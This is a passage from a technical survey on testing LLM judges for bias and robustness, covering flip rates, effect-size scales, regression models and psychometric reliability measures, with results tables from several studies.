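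Directional tests also show which way a judge errs. On AgentHarm, which covers harmful requests to AI agents, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of 16 transcripts edited to break the rules and passed 15 of 16 edited to follow them. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 14 and passed 12. Both were right on 26 of 32 transcripts, but Opus's errors were mostly too lenient and Gemini's mostly too strict.

Weak judges can also look unstable. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges on LLMBar, a benchmark about following instructions, and found that less accurate judges flipped more often when the order of the answers was swapped (a correlation of −0.957 between accuracy and flip rate). The small Qwen3-1.7B flipped on 32.0% of pairs and the stronger MiniMax models on 11.7% to 14.7%. A judge that always picks the same position flips on every order swap, but it doesn't flip when an answer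 is reworded or its layout is tidied, so it looks robust to those changes.

Hassell and colleagues found both patterns with MAWILE. They tested three judges on three datasets, using two models to write the perturbations. They report how often harmless edits flip the verdict (the invariant flip rate) and how often damaging edits make it worse (the degradation detection rate). The table covers the two datasets with directional tests: MT-Bench, where judges score conversations from 1 to 10, and GSM8K, where they mark solutions to maths problems as correct or incorrect. Accuracy and flip rates are from the runs in which Kimi K3 wrote the edits.

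| Dataset and judge | Accuracy | Invariant flips | Detection, Kimi K3 edits | Detection, Qwen3.8-Max edits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MT-Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.0% | 12.2% | 68.9% | 65.4% |
| MT-Bench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 53.6% | 5.7% | 65.4% | 62.9% |
| MT-Bench, Gemma 3 4B | 49.6% | 2.4% | 53.0% | 47.4% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.0% | 0.6% | 67.6% | 48.6% |
| GSM8K, GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.0% | 0.7% | 54.9% | 41.1% |
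| GSM8K, Gemma 3 4B | 90.8% | 3.6% | 9.2% | 10.0% |

On MT-Bench, the less accurate a judge was, the fewer invariant flips it made. Gemma, the smallest and least accurate model, therefore looked the most robust, but it also missed the most damage. On GSM8K, it was both the least robust and the least accurate, and it still accepted about nine in ten solutions that an edit had spoiled. On the third dataset, where judges compare two answers, Gemma again flipped the most, on about 14% to 16% of edits.

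The detection rate depends heavily on who writes the edits. Switching between the two writers changed it by 7.5 points on average, and by 19 points for DeepSeek on GSM8K, while the invariant flip rate changed by an average of 0.5 points. The detection rate also depends on the type of damage. In one audit on MT-Bench, DeepSeek missed every edit that broke a formatting requirement. A detection rate is therefore meaningful only alongside a description of the edits.

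The scoring rule in that audit also favored the judges. It tolerated a one-point change after a harmless edit but counted any drop after a damaging edit as detection, so small score changes could only help a judge.

### When performance should fall but doesn't

A directional test can also measure overall performance instead of single verdicts. In *Noise-Response Calibration*, Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026) gave 20 labelled examples from a dataset to GPT-5-mini and asked it to label more. They then added increasing amounts of random noise to the numbers it had to read, ran each noise level five times and fitted a line to performance against noise. A judge that uses the data should do worse as the data get worse, so the protocol treats the lack of a significant downward slope as a warning.

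Performance fell significantly on all four text datasets, where the noise was typos and missing words. On tables of data, it fell significantly on only 49 of 138 classification tasks and 5 of 21 regression tasks. Some of those 49 drops may be due to chance. The researchers tried two kinds of noise on each dataset, and on 17 of the 49 tasks performance fell under only one of them. With two tests per dataset at the 5% level, chance alone would produce roughly ten such cases.

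A score may stay the same under noise because the judge gives the most common label every time, or because it was already close to guessing, which is another floor effect. The judge may also be relying on text columns, which the noise left intact. On a liver disease dataset, accuracy clearly rose with the noise, so the judge must have been responding to the numbers. The protocol still classed the task as insensitive because it tests only for a fall in accuracy.

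If insensitivity marks a bad judge, accuracy on clean data should be lower where it occurs. Across 124 datasets, Khomiakov and Frellsen found a median accuracy of 61.8% on the insensitive ones and 69.1% on the others. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.6 to 18.6 points, so the result is inconclusive.

The floor can also distort comparisons between tasks. Accuracy fell about half as steeply on IMDB film reviews as on Yelp reviews. Khomiakov and Frellsen suggest this is because IMDB has two labels and Yelp has five, so guessing gives 50% accuracy on IMDB and 20% on Yelp. But accuracy fell as steeply on SST-2, another set of film reviews with two labels, as it did on Yelp, so the floor cannot be the whole explanation.

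### Reversing the answer, then the rubric

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) used larger changes than any of these. The researchers took 500 medical conversations from the HealthBench benchmark, each with one criterion for a good reply. Mistral-7B wrote one reply to meet the criterion and another to violate it, and Qwen2.5-7B judged both. The researchers inspected the replies and kept 493 pairs.

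| Verdict on the good reply, then on the bad one | Pairs | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Met, then violated (correct) | 186 | 37.7% |
| Met both times | 107 | 21.7% |
| Violated both times | 112 | 22.7% |
| Violated, then met (backwards) | 88 | 17.8% |

The judge kept its verdict on 44% of pairs after the reply was reversed. It accepted 59% of the good replies and 40% of the bad ones, so it did respond to the replies, but weakly for such a large change. A directional test has to check the direction of each change, because counting the backwards verdicts as successes would raise the sensitivity from 38% to 56%. Some of the changes may also be random, because the researchers ran the models at a temperature of 1 and did not measure a repeat flip rate.

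A second test kept the reply the same but reversed the criterion, using 1,000 conversations with replies from Gemma and from Llama. The verdict changed for only 16.8% of Gemma's replies and 32.2% of Llama's. For 82.4% of Gemma's replies, the judge marked both the criterion and its opposite as violated.

Some of those double rejections could be correct. If one criterion asks for the right dose and its reversed version asks for a wrong dose, a reply that mentions no dose fails both. Bagaria and colleagues checked the reversed criteria by hand, but a reversed criterion can mean the opposite of the original without covering every case the original leaves out. The invariance problem remains however many of the rejections were right. This judge answered "violated" in 91% of its verdicts on Gemma's replies, so harmless edits to those replies would have had few other verdicts to overturn.

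## How large is the shift, and on what scale?

A verdict changes only when the judge's probability for an answer crosses 0.5, so a flip doesn't show how far the preference moved. Suppose a judge gives the better of two answers a probability of 0.55, and a fake citation on the other answer lowers it to 0.48, which flips the verdict. If the citation instead lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.72, the verdict stays the same, although the probability falls more than three times as far.

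*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) measured how often an evaluator's verdict changes on a repeat run, depending on how close the original verdict was. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts in both orders, using a five-step scale from strong preference for one model to strong preference for the other. Averaging the two orders gave each prompt a margin between 0 (a tie) and 2. When Yorke sent the same prompts again, the outcome changed on 43.4% of those with a margin of 0, 33.8% at 0.5, 17.6% at 1, and about 5% at 1.5 and 2. The rate for ties is partly an effect of the counting rule, because any movement away from exactly 0 counts as a change. Still, a test set full of close pairs will produce a high flip rate even if the perturbation is small.

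### Changes in a score

For a judge that returns scores, the simplest measure of a shift's size is the mean change in points. Judges use the same scale differently, so testers often divide this change by the standard deviation of the judge's scores. A drop of 0.5 points is a quarter of a standard deviation if that standard deviation is 2, but a full one if it is 0.5. Scores are commonly bunched together. In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), nine LLM judges gave average scores that mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0 out of 1, so a shift of 0.02 would cover a fifth of that range.

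Some testers divide the mean change in score by the standard deviation of the changes. This ratio measures how uniform the effect is, not how large it is. If a cue lowers every score by almost exactly 0.1 points, the ratio is very large because the changes hardly vary, even though the shift is small.

The steps between points on a rubric may also be unequal. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) explain in *Skewed Score* that moving from 5 to 6 might cross a fundamental threshold, while moving from 9 to 10 might be a small improvement to an already good answer.

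The choice of scale can change how strong one cue looks relative to another. *Jagged Judges* had nine judges assess the same items with both a yes-or-no verdict and a rating from 1 to 5, and counted a rating as changed only if it moved by at least two points. On WildGuard, a safety dataset, a counterargument changed 17.9% of the verdicts and 3.4% of the ratings. A false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed changed 29.0% of the verdicts and 39.5% of the ratings. The false claim therefore looks 1.6 times as effective as the counterargument when measured by verdicts, and almost 12 times as effective when measured by ratings.

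With some LLMs, a tester can also see the probability of each possible score, and so measure shifts too small to change the printed number. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the average score, weighted by these probabilities, predicted human preferences better than the most probable score in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 9, its most probable scores tied on 17% of pairs, and on those pairs the averages were right 72% of the time. But asking GPT-4o to explain its judgment before scoring cut the spread of its distribution by more than half. For judges that write an explanation, a tester may have to estimate the choice probability from repeated runs.

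### Points, log-odds and Cohen's h

The change in choice probability is the obvious measure for a pairwise or accept-or-reject judge. An alternative uses odds, the probability of an outcome divided by the probability that it does not occur:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The effect is the log-odds with the cue minus the log-odds without it. A third measure, from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, is a compromise between the other two:

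Cohen's h = 2 arcsin(√p₂) − 2 arcsin(√p₁)

| Change | Points | Log-odds | Cohen's h |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% to 58% | +8 | +0.32 | +0.16 |
| 90% to 98% | +8 | +1.69 | +0.36 |
| Judge S's accuracy, 90% to 82% | −8 | −0.68 | −0.23 |
| Judge W's accuracy, 57% to 50% | −7 | −0.28 | −0.14 |

The first two changes are equal in points, but one raises the odds from 1 to 1.4 and the other raises them from 9 to 49. In the invented example, S and W lose nearly the same number of points, but S loses more than twice as much in log-odds. S's odds of being right fall by half, from 9 to about 4.6, while W's fall by a quarter, from about 1.3 to 1.

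Percentage points are the right scale for practical consequences. If a judge's accuracy falls by 8 points, it gets 80 more verdicts wrong in every 1,000, whatever its starting accuracy. Log-odds are better for comparing how strongly a cue affects judges that start at different levels, because the same shift in log-odds changes a probability less when that probability is near 0 or 1.

Log-odds, however, are unstable near 0% and 100%. In a test with 100 items, one extra correct verdict adds 0.70 to the log-odds when it raises accuracy from 98% to 99%, but 0.04 when it raises accuracy from 50% to 51%. At exactly 0% or 100%, the log-odds are infinite. Cohen's h stays finite, and its sampling error depends mainly on the number of items, which makes it convenient for planning a test.

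### Shifts in typed decision models

Because typed decision models return probabilities instead of text, a tester can see shifts that do not flip the verdict. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight such models in October 2026 and sent the same prompts to seven LLM judges, two from 2024 and five from 2026. They ran nine of CALM's tests and added three of their own: a fake citation on the better answer, padding on the better answer, and the neutral identity note. Each judge received 13,251 perturbed prompts and 972 originals, with each original sent twice.

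For each test they calculated two quantities:

mean shift = average of (p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)

noise floor = average of |p′ᵢ − pᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the probability of the answer that the cue targets, p̂ᵢ is its probability with the cue, and p′ᵢ is its probability when the original prompt is repeated. A positive shift means the cue makes the judge more likely to choose that answer, and a negative shift means the cue makes it less likely to.

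The noise floor was 0.003 for the median model, so even small shifts stood out. For Solar Decide it was about 0.10. A mean shift below the floor, such as Solar Decide's 0.06 towards a claimed majority, can still be real, because random changes cancel out in the mean but not in the floor.

The table gives the median shift for the typed decision models and the number of judges of each kind with a confirmed bias.

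| Cue | Median shift | Typed decision models biased (of 8) | 2026 LLM judges biased (of 5) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Emotional tone on either answer | −0.27 | 8 | 5 |
| Fake citation on the better answer | −0.17 | 7 | 5 |
| Fake citation on the worse answer | −0.12 | 7 | 3 |
| Claimed majority for the worse answer | +0.10 | 5 | 0 |
| Padding on the better answer | −0.06 | 3 | 5 |
| Second position | +0.05 | 8 | 0 |
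| Famous model's name on the worse answer | +0.04 | 3 | 0 |
| Neutral identity note | −0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Each typed decision model was biased in three to eight of the twelve tests. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone had the largest effect, lowering the median model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Some of that drop may reflect sound judgment, since the original answers differed in clarity and an emotional rewrite can make the better one less clear.

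The models were less likely to choose an answer when it had a citation. Their median accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was added to the worse answer, and fell to 41% when it was added to the better one. The citations were invented and sometimes implausible, so only a test with real citations could show whether this tendency is a flaw.

Many shifts left the verdict unchanged. In the tests of tone, order, claimed majorities and citations on the worse answer, the median model's probability moved by more than 0.10 without flipping the verdict on 19% to 24% of prompts. The verdict flipped about as often. A flip rate would not show the shifts that left the verdict unchanged, but a developer who used these probabilities as rewards in training would pass them on to the new model.

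With most of the tests pooled, the cue flipped 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those given with a probability above 0.9. In a regression covering all the tests where the verdict should stay, each additional 0.1 of confidence halved the odds of a flip. The exceptions were a tone or a citation on the better answer. Among verdicts given with a probability above 0.9, the tone flipped about half and the citation flipped 14%.

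Good calibration did not protect the models against bias. A well-calibrated judge is right on, for example, about 70% of the verdicts it gives with a probability of 0.7. On user questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 0.07 for D1 to 0.25 for Solar, which was 90% sure on average but right only 67% of the time. Yet D1 averaged more excess flips than Solar, 11.7 per 100 verdicts against 7.8. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between calibration error and bias changed sign between the two datasets. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but measuring calibration on clean prompts doesn't test how a cue changes a probability.

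### The smallest effect of interest

The 5-point threshold that Lukassen and colleagues used to confirm a bias is a smallest effect of interest, the smallest shift that a tester thinks matters. The threshold can also rule out a bias. If the whole confidence interval for the excess lies below 5 points, the judge counts as unbiased in that test, and if the interval includes 5, the result is unclear. A non-significant result cannot show that a judge is robust enough, because the test may have had too little data.

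The number of biases depends on the margin. Of the 88 combinations of model and test, 43 counted as biases with a 5-point margin, but 65 would with a 2-point margin and 30 with a 10-point margin. At 2 points, even the neutral note counts as a bias in four of the eight models. Lukassen and colleagues describe the choice of margin as a judgment call. A benchmark that has to separate models only 2 points apart would need a smaller margin than a rough filter for training data.

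The scale of the margin also matters. Dubois and colleagues describe a common "region of practical equivalence" that treats effects within 0.1 standard deviations, or about 0.18 in log-odds, as negligible. A fall of 0.18 in log-odds is 4.5 percentage points if the judge starts at 50% accuracy, but only 1.7 points if it starts at 90%. A fixed margin in log-odds therefore allows a smaller percentage-point drop when the judge is already accurate.

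### Dividing by the room left to move

Another way to compare judges with different starting points is to divide the shift by the room it had, often called headroom:

headroom effect = (value with cue − value without cue) / (maximum − value without cue)

Brown and colleagues used this scale to find out which features of a false note influence a judge. A pass-or-fail verdict was too coarse, so they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a list of seven or nine types of error and asked which ones an agent's failed run contained. In their illustration, a judge marks 2 of 12 types without the note and 8 with it. The increase of 6, out of a possible 10, is a headroom effect of 60%.

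Telling the judge in a note that an error was present moved it far more than asking it to check for one. The effect grew steadily as the wording became more certain, from "might" through "appears" and "likely" to "definitely".

The result depends on where the tester sets the limit. A rise from 50% to 58% covers 16% of the distance to 100%, and a rise from 90% to 98% covers 80%. For a loss of accuracy, the limit could be zero or the level of guessing, which is 50% here. With a limit of zero, S loses 9% of its accuracy and W loses 12%. With a limit of 50%, S loses a fifth of its advantage over guessing and W loses all of it. W looks more affected under either limit, whereas S looked more affected in log-odds.

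Chance is not the lowest possible score either, since a cue can mislead a judge into doing worse than guessing, as the emotional tone did. The scale also becomes unstable when a judge has little room left to move. If a judge has already marked 11 of 12 errors, marking one more counts as an effect of 100%.

### Curves of flip rate against strength

A single flip rate describes one strength of cue. If a tester can vary the strength, plotting the flip rate against it shows where the judge starts to give way. Let mᵢ be the log-odds by which a judge favours its verdict on item i, and suppose a cue pushes every item by s against that verdict. A verdict flips if s is larger than mᵢ, so:

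flip rate at strength s = share of items with mᵢ < s

Under this assumption, the curve shows only how close the original verdicts were. It rises early if many were nearly tied and stays low if most had wide margins.

The claimed majorities in the study by Lukassen and colleagues produce a real curve. For the typed decision models, the table shows the median share of verdicts that flipped and the median shift in probability towards the answer the majority supposedly preferred.

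| Claimed majority | Flipped verdicts | Shift in probability |
|---|---:|---:|
| 60% | 13% | +0.06 |
| 70% | 14% | +0.09 |
| 80% | 17% | +0.11 |
| 90% | 20% | +0.13 |

The shift doubles, while the flip rate grows by about half. For the 2026 LLM judges, the flip rate rises only from 7% to 11%.

Plotting a curve requires a cue that varies along one dimension. *Jagged Judges* ordered four kinds of pressure by sophistication: mild doubt, a counterargument, an expert's opinion and a false consensus. These changed 28.0%, 17.9%, 20.3% and 29.0% of WildGuard's yes-or-no verdicts, respectively, so the order isn't a scale of strength. The number of challenges is a better scale. Repeating any of the first three kinds for ten turns had almost no further effect after the second turn, and judges kept about 80% of their verdicts. When another LLM adapted its arguments to the judge's replies, judges also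 kept about 80% after one turn, but only about half after ten.

Strength is harder to define for edits to content, because a large change in wording may be irrelevant to the question. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (Le, Kurniawan and Lau, 2026) studied edits to questions and to models' written reasoning. An annotator rated each edit from 0, if it should not affect the answer, to 3, if it clearly supported a different answer. Gemini 3 Flash's ratings correlated with the annotator's at about 0.89. The distance between embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning, had a correlation close to zero with the annotator's ratings. By Gemini's ratings, over half of the edits to reasoning in an existing dataset were at level 0 or 1, so a model that ignored those edits may have been right to do so.

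The same ratings could combine invariance and directional tests for judges. A good judge's flip rate should be near zero at level 0 and high at level 3.

### Regression models

In most real data, several things vary at once: the judge, the item, the length of the answer and the model that wrote it. A regression estimates the effect of each with the others held fixed. In *Skewed Score*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute show how to do this for judges. To test for a preference for longer answers, for instance, they model each pairwise choice as:

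log-odds of choosing the first answer = pair effect + judge effect + (judge's length slope × difference in length)

The pair effect captures which of the two models tends to write better answers, so the length slope measures how much extra length sways each judge in comparisons of the same two models.

For scores, the paper's regression relies on the assumption that the judge places each answer on a hidden continuous scale, and that cutpoints divide this scale into the scores the judge gives. For example, a value between the third and fourth cutpoints produces a score of 4. Because the regression estimates the cutpoints from the data, it can show whether some scores cover a wider stretch of the hidden scale than others. All the examples in the paper use simulated data, so they explain the method but provide no evidence about real judges.

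Ignoring differences between items can shrink an estimated effect. Suppose a judge has a 10% chance of choosing the target answer on half the items and a 90% chance on the rest, and a cue adds 1.0 to the log-odds on every item. The chances rise to 23% and 96%, so the overall rate goes from 50% to about 60%, a change of only 0.39 in log-odds. A regression with a term for each item could recover the 1.0, given enough verdicts per item. For the same reason, the log-odds changes of 0.68 for S and 0.28 for W measure the change in overall accuracy, not the shift on a typical item.

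Regression is especially useful when the tester can't perturb the property of interest. Spiliopoulou and colleagues wanted to know whether judges favour their own answers. A judge may score its own answers higher simply because they are better, so the researchers used human ratings to account for quality:

judge's score = judge's leniency + (sensitivity × human score) + self-bias + family bias

The analysis also includes a term for each criterion, such as helpfulness. The self-bias term applies only when the judge wrote the answer, and the family-bias term only when a related model did. On 5,364 answers, the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down.

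If the human ratings are noisy, the correction removes only part of the real difference in quality, and the rest can look like self-bias in a strong model or self-criticism in a weak one. That may explain part of the pattern, although the older GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured its own answers.

Showing the judge false author labels can separate the two causes more directly. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) varied the displayed author independently of the actual one, using answers matched for quality. After excluding two judges that discriminated poorly between answers, it estimated an effect of 0.47 for the label and 0.08 for the actual author. Only the label's effect was statistically significant.

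*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies a similar model to a panel of judges under several conditions, including perturbed ones:

log-odds(i, j, c) = aⱼqᵢ + bⱼ + δ_c + κ_jc + noise

For item i, judge j and condition c, qᵢ is the preference the panel shares on the item, aⱼ is how strongly the judge responds to that preference, and bⱼ is the judge's general tendency to choose candidate A. The effect of the condition consists of δ_c, the shift common to all the judges, and κ_jc, the judge's deviation from that shift. Separating the two shows whether a cue exposes a weakness of one judge or of the whole panel.

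Typed decision models seem to largely share the same weaknesses. Lukassen and colleagues found that the choice of test explained 25% of the variation in probability shifts, compared with 1.4% for the choice of model. Five of the eight models come from the Qwen family, so models in a more varied set might differ more.

### When effects have opposite signs

The model in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* has one effect per judge and condition, so opposite effects on different items can cancel, as in any signed shift.

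A small mean shift can hide changes in individual verdicts. When Lukassen and colleagues swapped the order of the answers for Perplexity's Decider, the mean shift was −0.01, but 8% of the verdicts flipped. The model never changed a verdict when they repeated a prompt. Averaging over judges can also hide effects. All eight typed decision models had a position bias, but five leaned towards the second position and three towards the first, so the average shift was only about 0.02.

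Overall scores can be just as misleading. When Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the evaluated model's score moved by only 0.18 points on a 100-point scale, but the outcome changed on 38.3% of prompts, 19 percentage points more than when Yorke reran GPT-4.1.

Positive and negative shifts can cancel out in the signed mean, so it helps to report the mean absolute shift as well. Random changes also add to the absolute shift, so the tester should compare it with the noise floor.

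A tester who suspects that the cue affects some kinds of item differently can add an interaction term to a regression to estimate the difference. *AMEL* (2026) used one to study how earlier messages in a conversation bias the judgments of 12 models. Compared with a neutral history, a history dominated by "yes" raised the bias score by 0.200 on ambiguous items. The interaction for clearly negative items was −0.196, so the effect on those items was only 0.004.

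## What does psychometrics add?

Psychometrics is the study of how to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as ability or personality. Much of it carries over to AI evaluators, because exams also involve answers of varying quality, a marking scheme and markers who make mistakes.

Two of its central ideas are reliability and validity. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things measured:

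reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

Validity is whether the scores measure what the tester thinks they measure. A judge that always rewards length can be highly reliable but invalid as a measure of quality.

Reliability depends on the items being measured as well as on the instrument, because the formula includes the true variance. If a judge's scores have an error variance of 1, its reliability is 0.9 on answers with a true variance of 9 but only 0.5 on answers with a true variance of 1, even though the judge is equally precise in both cases. A reliability figure therefore describes an instrument used on a particular set of items.

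### Internal consistency on a checklist

KR-20, a formula that Kuder and Richardson published in 1937, estimates reliability from a single sitting of a test with right-or-wrong questions:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²)

K is the number of questions, pⱼ is the share of people who get question j right, and s² is the variance of the total scores. KR-20 is close to 1 if people who do well on one question tend to do well on the others, and close to 0 if the questions are unrelated.

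A judge that ticks off points on a checklist produces the same kind of data. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short answers to science questions, each against ten points. Zhu built the answers from chosen points, so the correct verdicts were known. On the 180 answers with readable verdicts, Haiku got 4.72% of the points wrong and its KR-20 was 0.5223. A perfect judge would have had almost the same KR-20, since the correct verdicts gave 0.5231. Zhu calls this comparison the gold-computed null.

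The close match is partly a coincidence. If Haiku's errors had been independent, KR-20 would have fallen to about 0.470, but the errors clustered within questions and answers, which raised it. Zhu's simulation is stronger evidence. It held the error rate at 4.72% and varied how much the answers differed in the number of points they covered, and KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. A judge with 20% errors scored 0.457 on one set of answers, about the same as the 0.451 that a judge with 10% errors scored on a less varied set.

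A high value isn't necessarily good either. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judges score answers for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. A checklist of them would look very consistent, but only because the judges hardly distinguished between the criteria. A cue that should affect only the style score might then change the correctness score too.

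Error rates describe the judge more directly than KR-20 does, but unlike KR-20, they require correct labels. Haiku was too lenient, accepting 10.4% of the points that an answer lacked and rejecting 0.1% of those it contained.

### Generalisability theory

Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, divides the variance in scores among its sources. A facet is a condition of the measurement that could reasonably have been different, such as the judge, the wording of the prompt, the set of items or the repetition. If several judges score the same answers under several wordings, with repeated runs, the variance has these components:

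- answers: real differences in quality, plus any bias that all the judges and wordings share;
- judges and wordings: differences in severity, which raise or lower every score equally;
- answer × judge and answer × wording: disagreements about which answers are better;
- judge × wording, and the combination of all three;
- repeated runs: random variation, along with anything left unexplained.

A tester who only wants to rank the answers can ignore severity. The generalisability coefficient for n_w wordings, n_j judges and n_r runs is then:

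G = V(a) / [V(a) + V(aw)/n_w + V(aj)/n_j + V(awj)/(n_w × n_j) + V(run)/(n_w × n_j × n_r)]

V is the variance of a component, and a, w and j stand for answers, wordings and judges. Extra runs reduce only the formula's last term, while extra judges reduce every error term except V(aw)/n_w.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) works through an example with simulated ratings of 120 written requests. Repeated runs of a single judge and wording agreed very well, with a typical coefficient of 0.93, but G was much lower when other judges and wordings counted as possible conditions.

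| Wordings × judges × runs | Calls per answer | G |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 |

Kishore had also built a preference for longer requests into all the simulated LLM judges. A bias that every judge shares counts as signal in G, so their combined scores still had high reliability. The scores also had a correlation of 0.88 with the human average. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between LLM and human scores with request length.

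*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied the method to real scores. Twelve LLM judges each marked 977 Brazilian practice essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The essays and their topics accounted for 60.2% of the variance, judge severity for 16.7%, and disagreements between judges about particular essays for 14.3%. Differences between repeat runs accounted for 7.8%, so a tester who measured only those would have missed most of the error.

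To separate a judge's habitual errors from real differences between answers, a tester needs either correct verdicts to compare against or a design that varies the judge or its prompt. Repeating the same prompt is not enough, because a deterministic judge has perfect repeat reliability however bad it is. Zhu proposes giving a judge the same answers and checklist with several wordings of the instructions. In a simulation with a deterministic judge, this design estimated the effect of wording correctly on average. With only three wordings, however, the reliability estimates were imprecise, ranging from 0.67 to 0.99 in the middle 90% of simulated studies. Kishore suggests using six to ten wordings.

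A tester can also treat a perturbation as a facet. If several judges see every item with and without a cue, the judge × cue component measures how much the judges differ in their average response to the cue. The judge × cue × item component includes effects that cancel out in that average, but the tester needs repeated runs to separate it from noise.

### An item-response test of judges

Item response theory models the probability of each response from hidden quantities, such as a student's ability and a question's difficulty. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used a version that Fumiko Samejima developed in 1969 for graded scores:

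P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here θ is the hidden quality of an answer, βₖ is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving a score of at least k, and α is how sharply the scores respond to quality. Choi and colleagues gave seven judges each prompt in its original form and with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. Each version of the prompt has its own α and βₖ, but an answer has the same θ under every version.

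The paper derives two measures of consistency from this model. The first, C_V, is based on the variance of θ among answers that received the same score. This variance is averaged for each version of the prompt, and C_V is the standard deviation of these averages divided by their mean. A judge with a C_V below 0.1 counts as consistent. The second, marginal reliability, is the variance of the estimated qualities divided by the sum of that variance and the average uncertainty of the estimates. The cut-off is 0.7, and Choi and colleagues read a lower value as a sign that the model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge".

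Zhu objects that marginal reliability, like KR-20, depends on how varied the answers are, and the results of Choi and colleagues support this. When the judges rated whether chat replies were understandable, all seven had reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53, which would class them all as incapable. On image tasks they all reached at least 0.80, although their ratings had almost no correlation with human ratings. Reliability also depends on the rating scale. When GPT-4o judged how natural a reply sounded, its reliability rose from 0.57 on a three-point scale to 0.95 on a five-point scale.

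Comparing judges is safer when they score the same answers on the same scale. For helpfulness, the value was 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.67 for GPT-4o-mini, which suggests a difference between the models. But the quality estimates come from each judge's own scores, so a mistake that a judge makes under every version of the prompt counts as quality. A value below 0.7 is a reason not to rely on the judge's scores for those answers, but it is weak evidence about the model's general ability.

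C_V avoids part of this problem because it varies the prompt, but it can miss a large effect. Suppose a typo raises every score by one point, and no answer already had the top score. Answers that shared a score before still do, so the variance within each group is unchanged and C_V is zero. The β thresholds would reveal the shift, so they belong in the results as well.

### Severity as a property of the judge

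The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre introduced in 1989, has a separate term for severity:

ln(P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = θ − δ − λ − τₖ

θ is again the quality of the response, δ is the difficulty of the criterion, λ is the judge's severity, and τₖ is the difficulty of reaching score k from the score below. All four are in log-odds, so the model can express a perturbation as a change in severity.

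Judges can differ greatly in severity even when their scores correlate about equally well with human scores. In Sunkavalli's study, all twelve judges' scores had correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 with the human scores. But on average, Llama 3.3 70B marked the essays 30 points higher than the humans did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked them 189 points lower. The correlation stays the same if a judge raises or lowers every score by the same amount. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, enough to make an unchanged group of students seem much worse.

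*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses the model to measure the effect of question order. Nine LLMs rated social media comments with a ten-question survey about hate speech, first in the original order and then in reverse. Reversing the order made four LLMs significantly less likely to give the more hateful rating. These four had the lowest scores on a general capability index. The effect was largest for GPT-OSS 120B, whose odds of giving the more hateful rating fell by a factor of 1.84. The paper describes this LLM as roughly half as likely to raise its rating, but only the odds fell by that much. A probability of 50% would fall to 35%.

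Using a single severity figure means assuming that a judge is equally strict on every item, so it helps to examine the ratings that the psychometric model fails to predict. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted separate Rasch models to human ratings of 1,600 news summaries and to ratings by 17 small LLMs. For each summary and criterion, they calculated the average gap between the actual and predicted ratings, which they call residual hardness. The human and LLM estimates of quality correlated at 0.37, but the residual hardness values correlated at only 0.15. LLMs had the most extra trouble with factual consistency.

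The items people find hard may therefore differ from those on which LLM judges are inconsistent. This is a possible weakness of using human labels to separate clear cases from ambiguous ones, as Weng and colleagues did with safety records.

### Null tests with identical answers

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge prefers one of two identical answers. The test needs no human labels, because a tie is the only correct verdict. The paper calls such a preference "dark current", the engineering term for the small current a camera sensor produces even in complete darkness.

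In the main study, two Qwen models each saw 102 duplicated answers under a neutral prompt and a stricter one. Neither model ever preferred a copy. With no failures in 102 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.9%, since a judge with that rate would pass all 102 trials about 5% of the time.

A judge that always declared a tie would also pass, so Usami and colleagues paired each answer with a worse one and required the judge to pick the better answer. Both models passed with the neutral prompt. Both failed with the stricter one, with lower confidence limits of 0.539 and 0.745 against a required 0.75. In an earlier experiment, a stricter prompt stopped one model from showing any preference between answers of equal quality, but also cut its success at spotting a small difference in quality from 94% to 50%, mostly because the model declared ties instead.

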